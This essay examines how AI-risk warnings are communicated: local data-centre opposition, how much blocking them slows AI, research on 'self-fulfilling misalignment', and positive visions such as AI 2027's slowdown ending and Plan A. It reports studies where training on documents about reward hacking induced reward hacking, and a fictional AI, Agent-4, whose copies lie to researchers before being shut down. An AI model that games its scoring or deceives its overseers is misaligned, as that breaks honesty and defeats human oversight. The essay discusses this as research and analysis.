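Most local opposition to data centers seems to have causes other than AI warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes residents worried about power bills, noise and disruption. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion by March 2025, before *AI 2027* came out. Residents' reasons included electricity prices, water, noise and property values, which would matter just as much if the data centers weren't used for AI.

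Complaints about data centres' electricity use are stronger than those about their water use. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and might use up to 12% by 2028, so worries about the grid are reasonable. Water use is a small problem nationally, though one large site can strain a dry county's supply. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that AI safety people and broader anti-AI groups struggle to agree on water use.

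The link with AI risk has more support in national politics. In December 2025 Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new AI data centres so that democracy could catch up with the technology, which is an argument about AI itself rather than about noise. After the warnings of September 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) connected an attack on a laboratory with growing anxiety about an AI doomsday. The attackers left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. This shows that hostility to AI can extend to data centres, but not why the attackers named them as a target.

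Opposition to data centres can also lead to violence without any fear of extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a local project, and a note there read "No data centers". Police hadn't announced a motive. Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres in a year. Officials like Gibson would probably still be at risk if warnings about extinction stopped.

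Whether blocking data centres slows dangerous work depends on how much computing power it removes and how quickly companies replace it. Suppose a company's computing power triples every year and protesters permanently remove 10% of it. The company then reaches any given level of computing power about 35 days later than it would have (ln(1/0.9) ÷ ln 3 = 0.096 years). If it rebuilds half of the lost capacity elsewhere, the delay falls to about 17 days. It could avoid even that delay by keeping its most advanced training runs going and giving customers slower service.

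Companies can also build data centres in many other places. In April 2026 Platformer described Maine as about to become the first American state to temporarily ban their construction, but companies could still have built in the other 49. OpenAI and its partners had announced a large site in Abu Dhabi the year before. Moving abroad could make the work harder for American regulators to inspect, and fear of losing to China would give politicians a reason to override local objections.

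A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid than a council's refusal and could delay the largest projects substantially, but it wouldn't require anyone to test a model, and it wouldn't stop a company from using a dangerous one internally. Opposing a data centre therefore makes sense for people who object to its noise, but people who fear extinction would do better to demand limits on the most powerful systems wherever companies run them.

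### Scenarios as training text

Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, including published AI risk scenarios. If most stories about AI in that text depict it deceiving people and seizing power, a model playing the part of an AI might reproduce that behaviour. In a 2025 essay, the AI researcher Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment and suggested that developers filter such material out of training data.

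Experiments show that training a model on descriptions of AI misbehaviour can make it misbehave more. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents claiming that Claude often exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The models then exploited such flaws more often, even though the documents contained no examples of how to do so. Documents claiming the opposite made models exploit them less. Further training like that used for commercial models removed the most severe behaviour, so frightening text on the web may have little effect on a finished product.

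In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI affects the behaviour of models trained on it from the start. They built several models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied how much of the training text described well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Extra text about bad behaviour made the models choose harmful options more often, but extra text about good behaviour had a much larger effect, reducing those choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects without eliminating them.

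*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) found something similar in older Claude models. Training on stories of AIs behaving well reduced misbehaviour, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to almost nothing in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training it directly on cases resembling the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits, so what it learned from the broader material carried over better.

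These experiments don't show that *AI 2027* makes models dangerous, because the researchers chose the text and gave the models a great deal of it. One scenario is a tiny part of a commercial model's training data, which also includes decades of novels and film scripts about murderous machines. Reviews, summaries and imitations of a popular scenario increase its share. But companies choose what their models train on, and they can leave out a scenario or add better stories far more easily than all the world's writers could agree to stop writing about hostile AI.

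## Positive visions published alongside warnings

People who publish warnings about AI can also publish a "positive vision", a phrase campaigners and company heads use for several kinds of writing. Some describe a good outcome, some describe how people avoid the danger, and some give planners a range of futures, a few of which turn out well.

### Different kinds of vision

The best-known picture of a good outcome is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person, and asks what the next five to ten years would bring if everything went right. For each field, he considers how much extra intelligence would speed up progress before something else, such as the time cells take to grow, became the limit.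 He thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists can dispute that figure, which makes the essay easier to criticise than most utopias. But Amodei assumes that people have already dealt with the risks, and he doesn't explain how.

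The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is mostly about how the good outcome is reached. After the committee's vote, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate. Researchers question the isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. The company then builds Safer-1, which reasons in plain English that people can read. The AI Futures Project estimates that reasoning this way makes Safer-1 much less useful, so that it speeds up AI research 20-fold instead of the 70-fold Agent-4 achieved. To keep China from overtaking OpenBrain, the president makes the company's American rivals sell it most of their computing power.

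One reader, Wei Dai, asked why an AI as capable as Agent-4 would let people cut its memory link without resisting. According to the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo replied that Agent-4 might be much better at research than at office politics, or that the committee might act before it found out. He also accepted that the question could be a reason to find the whole ending less plausible. A story like this can show that a good outcome is conceivable, but readers shouldn't treat it as a plan, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors asked them not to.

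The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote its study *The future of AI* for policymakers. It contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios range from a plateau, in which AI stays useful but narrow, to a take-off, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They also differ in whether one developer dominates or many compete.

Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that could change important policy decisions and kept nine. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding agreement on AI safety, which gave 512 possible combinations of answers. They discarded the combinations they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with advice from 20 experts. They considered estimating how likely each story was but decided not to. The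 experts included Kokotajlo and Lifland, so the study isn't a fully independent check on *AI 2027*.

The choice of what was relevant made the set gloomier, even though the method looks neutral. The researchers left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. They explained that these futures were less useful for planning, though they didn't consider them unlikely. That makes sense for officials preparing for trouble, but a member of the public who reads all ten endings could easily conclude that such models always lead to disaster.

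### A recommendation with a happy ending

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a vision that it does recommend. In it, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 because the United States and China agree to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the scenario is deliberately wishful in one respect, which is that American leaders make only good choices. Everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when that benefits them.

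The deal therefore has to work between governments that don't trust each other. Each country locates its AI chips and moves them to data centres that the other can inspect. Both then let AI improve at the same rate, up to a limit that they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use that AI to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

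The story also describes how people would benefit. A payment to every American citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices, and AI cures various diseases. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Alexander, who did some of the writing, calls this part a "pleasant fantasy".

Kokotajlo's team is much less hopeful than its story. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%. By these estimates, the chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe is between about 4% (0.05 × 0.85) and 17% (0.20 × 0.85). He told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

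Other groups that worry about AI have encouraged hopeful scenarios. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, ran a contest for accounts of a good world in 2045 with human-level AI. Entrants had to supply a timeline of how the world got there. In 2025 the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published *AI Pathways*, which describes two hopeful scenarios for 2035. In one, developers build AI mainly as tools that people control. In the other, defensive technologies advance faster than dangerous ones.

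### What a vision adds to a warning

Alexander's main argument for Plan A is that nobody can regulate AI sensibly without knowing what they are aiming for. He wants readers to treat the plan as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres or weakening safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result would be better than Plan A. A warning alone doesn't help them make this comparison, because someone who believes that AI could kill everyone might support either proposal. A published plan is also available in a crisis, when officials may have little time to write their own.

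Hope might also keep people working on the problem. Amodei thinks fear motivates people but isn't enough, and that they also need something to fight for. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the risks, he adds that believing doom is inevitable is self-fulfilling. That is most plausible for people with some influence, such as a researcher who leaves the field because it seems hopeless. Hopeful stories may also be useful training text for AI systems, though companies could write such stories without publishing them.

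A third benefit is that readers can compare paths and see which decisions matter, but only if the paths separate at a decision somebody could make. The two endings of the Centre for Future Generations' plateau scenario separate when a company tries one last enormous training run. The run disappoints in the good ending, "A bright winter", and succeeds in the bad one, "Decentralised mayhem", so the difference is mostly luck. A more useful comparison comes later in the bad ending, when governments decide not to restrict downloadable models because public services rely on them. Criminals then use altered versions for a wave of hacking.

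### Promotion, complacency and disagreement

Amodei raises the most obvious objection when he writes that AI companies sound like propagandists when describing the technology's benefits. He gives this as one reason Anthropic mostly discusses risks. His company sells the kind of system that is supposed to cure the diseases, so Serazio's complaint about warnings as advertising applies at least as well to promises. One way to judge a vision is to ask what the industry would have to give up. Plan A would make companies publish almost everything about their research except the models themselves, which is a lot to ask of businesses that compete on secret methods. A comparable sacrifice for Anthropic is harder to find in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

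Positive visions could also make the danger seem less urgent. Amodei writes that many of AI's benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything, and a hurried reader may remember only the first half. Authors can reply that they make the good outcome conditional on action and say how likely they think it is, which is a good answer if readers notice. Plan A's odds came up in an interview about the plan, so someone who sees only a summary of the story may miss them and remember the $1.6 million payments.

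The objection I find hardest to answer is that visions hide disagreement about what is good.

People agree more easily that extinction would be bad than on what should happen instead. In the AI Futures Project's slowdown ending, the committee wonders whether its AI should serve all humans or just Americans, but its members "mostly try to avoid having to answer questions like this". Plan A describes a country where only 8% of people work, which some readers will see as a liberation and others as a disaster. The team moved its ideas about dividing up the galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement because it worried that policymakers would find them weird.

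Publishing a positive vision may cause allies who agree about the danger to fall out over how to divide the galaxies. The usual reply is that people disagree anyway, and a published vision gives them something specific to criticise. For example, a reader of the Plan A announcement asked why a government that thought AI companies were too powerful wouldn't simply take them over, which was a useful question about a gap in the plan. Campaigners can limit disputes between allies by describing the next ten years in detail and leaving the distant future open.

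### Which kind of hope leads to action

Climate researchers have studied hope for much longer than AI researchers have, and they distinguish between its sources. In *Hope and climate change* (2012), Maria Ojala surveyed young people in Sweden. Those who were hopeful because they trusted that they and others could do something about climate change tended to behave in more environmentally friendly ways, while those who were hopeful because they played down the problem tended to do less.

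*How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (Marlon et al., 2019) reports a similar pattern among Americans. People who drew hope from human action were more likely to support climate policy and to be willing to get involved in politics, while people who expected God or nature to solve the problem were less likely to do either. Some doubt was also associated with engagement, as long as people didn't think it was already too late. These surveys can't show that hope caused the action, because people who are already active may become hopeful through working with others.

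Experimental results are more mixed. Lauren Feldman and P. Sol Hart (2016), in *Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism*, found that news stories suggesting that political action could work made readers more hopeful, and that hopeful readers were more willing to take such action. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding (2016) gave people optimistic, pessimistic or neutral messages about progress in cutting carbon emissions. The optimistic message left people less motivated to help than the pessimistic one did, apparently because it made climate change seem less risky and less distressing.

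Readers seem to have taken progress on emissions as a sign that things would be all right. A hopeful message about AI could fail in the same way. For example, news that companies have let in outside evaluators might persuade readers that somebody else is handling the problem. The message would need to make clear what the evaluators can't do and what others still need to do.

Ending on a positive note, as is commonly advised, may not help either. In *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals*, Brandi Morris and colleagues (2020) found that pessimistic endings increased people's sense of risk in two studies, and their belief that their own actions mattered in a third.

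No published study appears to have tested the same AI warning with and without a positive vision. The Oxford dissertation experiment that Johanna described comes closest, and its hopeful article raised perceived risk the least, which fits the climate results. But that article was hopeful about efforts to reduce the danger, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of adding a vision of cured diseases or shared wealth to a warning.

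### Hospital waits and grand promises

One randomised survey tested descriptions of a good future with AI, but without an accompanying warning. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), from Teneo, a consultancy that helps companies win arguments, measured support for the increasing use of AI, not for safety measures. In February 2026, Teneo's pollster randomly assigned 2,004 British adults to six groups of roughly 330. Five groups each read a different message of about 130 to 140 words, and the control group read none.

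| Message | Support for increasing use of AI |
| --- | --- |
| None (control group) | 45% |
| AI will make Britain a global success story | 48% |
| AI can make us all better off | 46% |
| AI will revolutionise our public services | 56% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52% |
| AI can be developed and used safely and responsibly | 45% |

Only the message about public services produced a statistically significant rise compared with no message. With groups of this size, the margin of error on its 11-point gain is about 7.5 points either way. Its 4-point lead over the message about everyday life could easily be due to chance.

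Teneo concludes that a modest promise of shorter waits and better care in the National Health Service (NHS) beat more dramatic visions, which is a reasonable guess that the experiment didn't test. The winning message also mentioned new treatments for cancer and dementia, better cyber-defences and catching terrorists, and its title promised a revolution. Teneo drew its emphasis on modest benefits from the reasons given by people who liked the message, 27% of whom mentioned shorter NHS waits and 13% medical research. A proper test would show one group a message only about waiting times and another a message only about curing cancer.

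The reassurance message, which described regulation, testing and international cooperation, is more relevant to people who publish warnings. Readers found it particularly believable and relevant, but their support for AI was the same as the control group's. The message could still be useful to safety campaigners, because it might have raised support for the regulation it described, which Teneo didn't measure. The public services message wouldn't necessarily help them, since people who become keener on AI may want fewer restrictions on it.

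If people really do prefer familiar benefits, Plan A's enormous payments are probably a poor way to introduce the plan to the public. A campaigner could instead say that careful development would still shorten hospital waits. That claim is easier to believe, and AI much weaker than superintelligence could provide most of the benefit.

### Adding a response to a warning

The following invented paragraph is typical of short warnings about AI.

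> AI companies are using AI to build more powerful AI. Within a few years, this could produce systems that are smarter than any human and have goals nobody intended. Rivals will overtake any company that stops alone. If all the companies carry on, humanity could lose control for good.

A reader who believes this has nothing to do except worry. A revised version could keep those sentences and add a response based on Plan A.

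> The United States and China could agree to slow down together. Nearly all the chips that matter are in large data centres, and each country could check the other's centres for a small fraction of their cost. That could give researchers ten more years to make AI safe. Voters could ask their candidates whether they would negotiate such a deal.

The addition is only four sentences long, but it introduces several claims that the original didn't need to defend.

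| Claim | What would support it | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both governments could agree | Talks, or public commitments from both | An argument that China is behind and would prefer an enforced tie |
| Inspectors could find nearly all the chips | A trial search using sales records | The AI Futures Project's estimate of 98.5% |
| Checking would be cheap and reliable | Devices that survive attempts to cheat them | An estimated 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre, with technology one to two years from ready |
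| Ten years would help enough | Steady progress on making AI safe | Kokotajlo isn't sure that a decade would be enough |
| Asking candidates would make a deal likelier | Candidates changing position after voters ask | None specific to this deal |

The claims about chips are the easiest to check, because engineers could build the devices and invite others to try to defeat them. The last claim matters most to ordinary readers, since health research suggests that people respond better when they believe the recommended action works. It also has the least support. A writer could honestly say that a deal is unlikely, and that it becomes even less likely if no voters raise it with candidates.

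Researchers could test the revision by randomly assigning people to read the original paragraph, the version with a response, one with a description of a good future, or one with both, and then offering everyone the same petition. If 25% of those who read the original signed, roughly the share in Social Change Lab's British trial, detecting a rise to 30% would take about 1,250 people per group, or 5,000 in total. The researchers should also ask readers how serious they think the danger is, because the hopeful versions might lead some people to sign while making others stop worrying.
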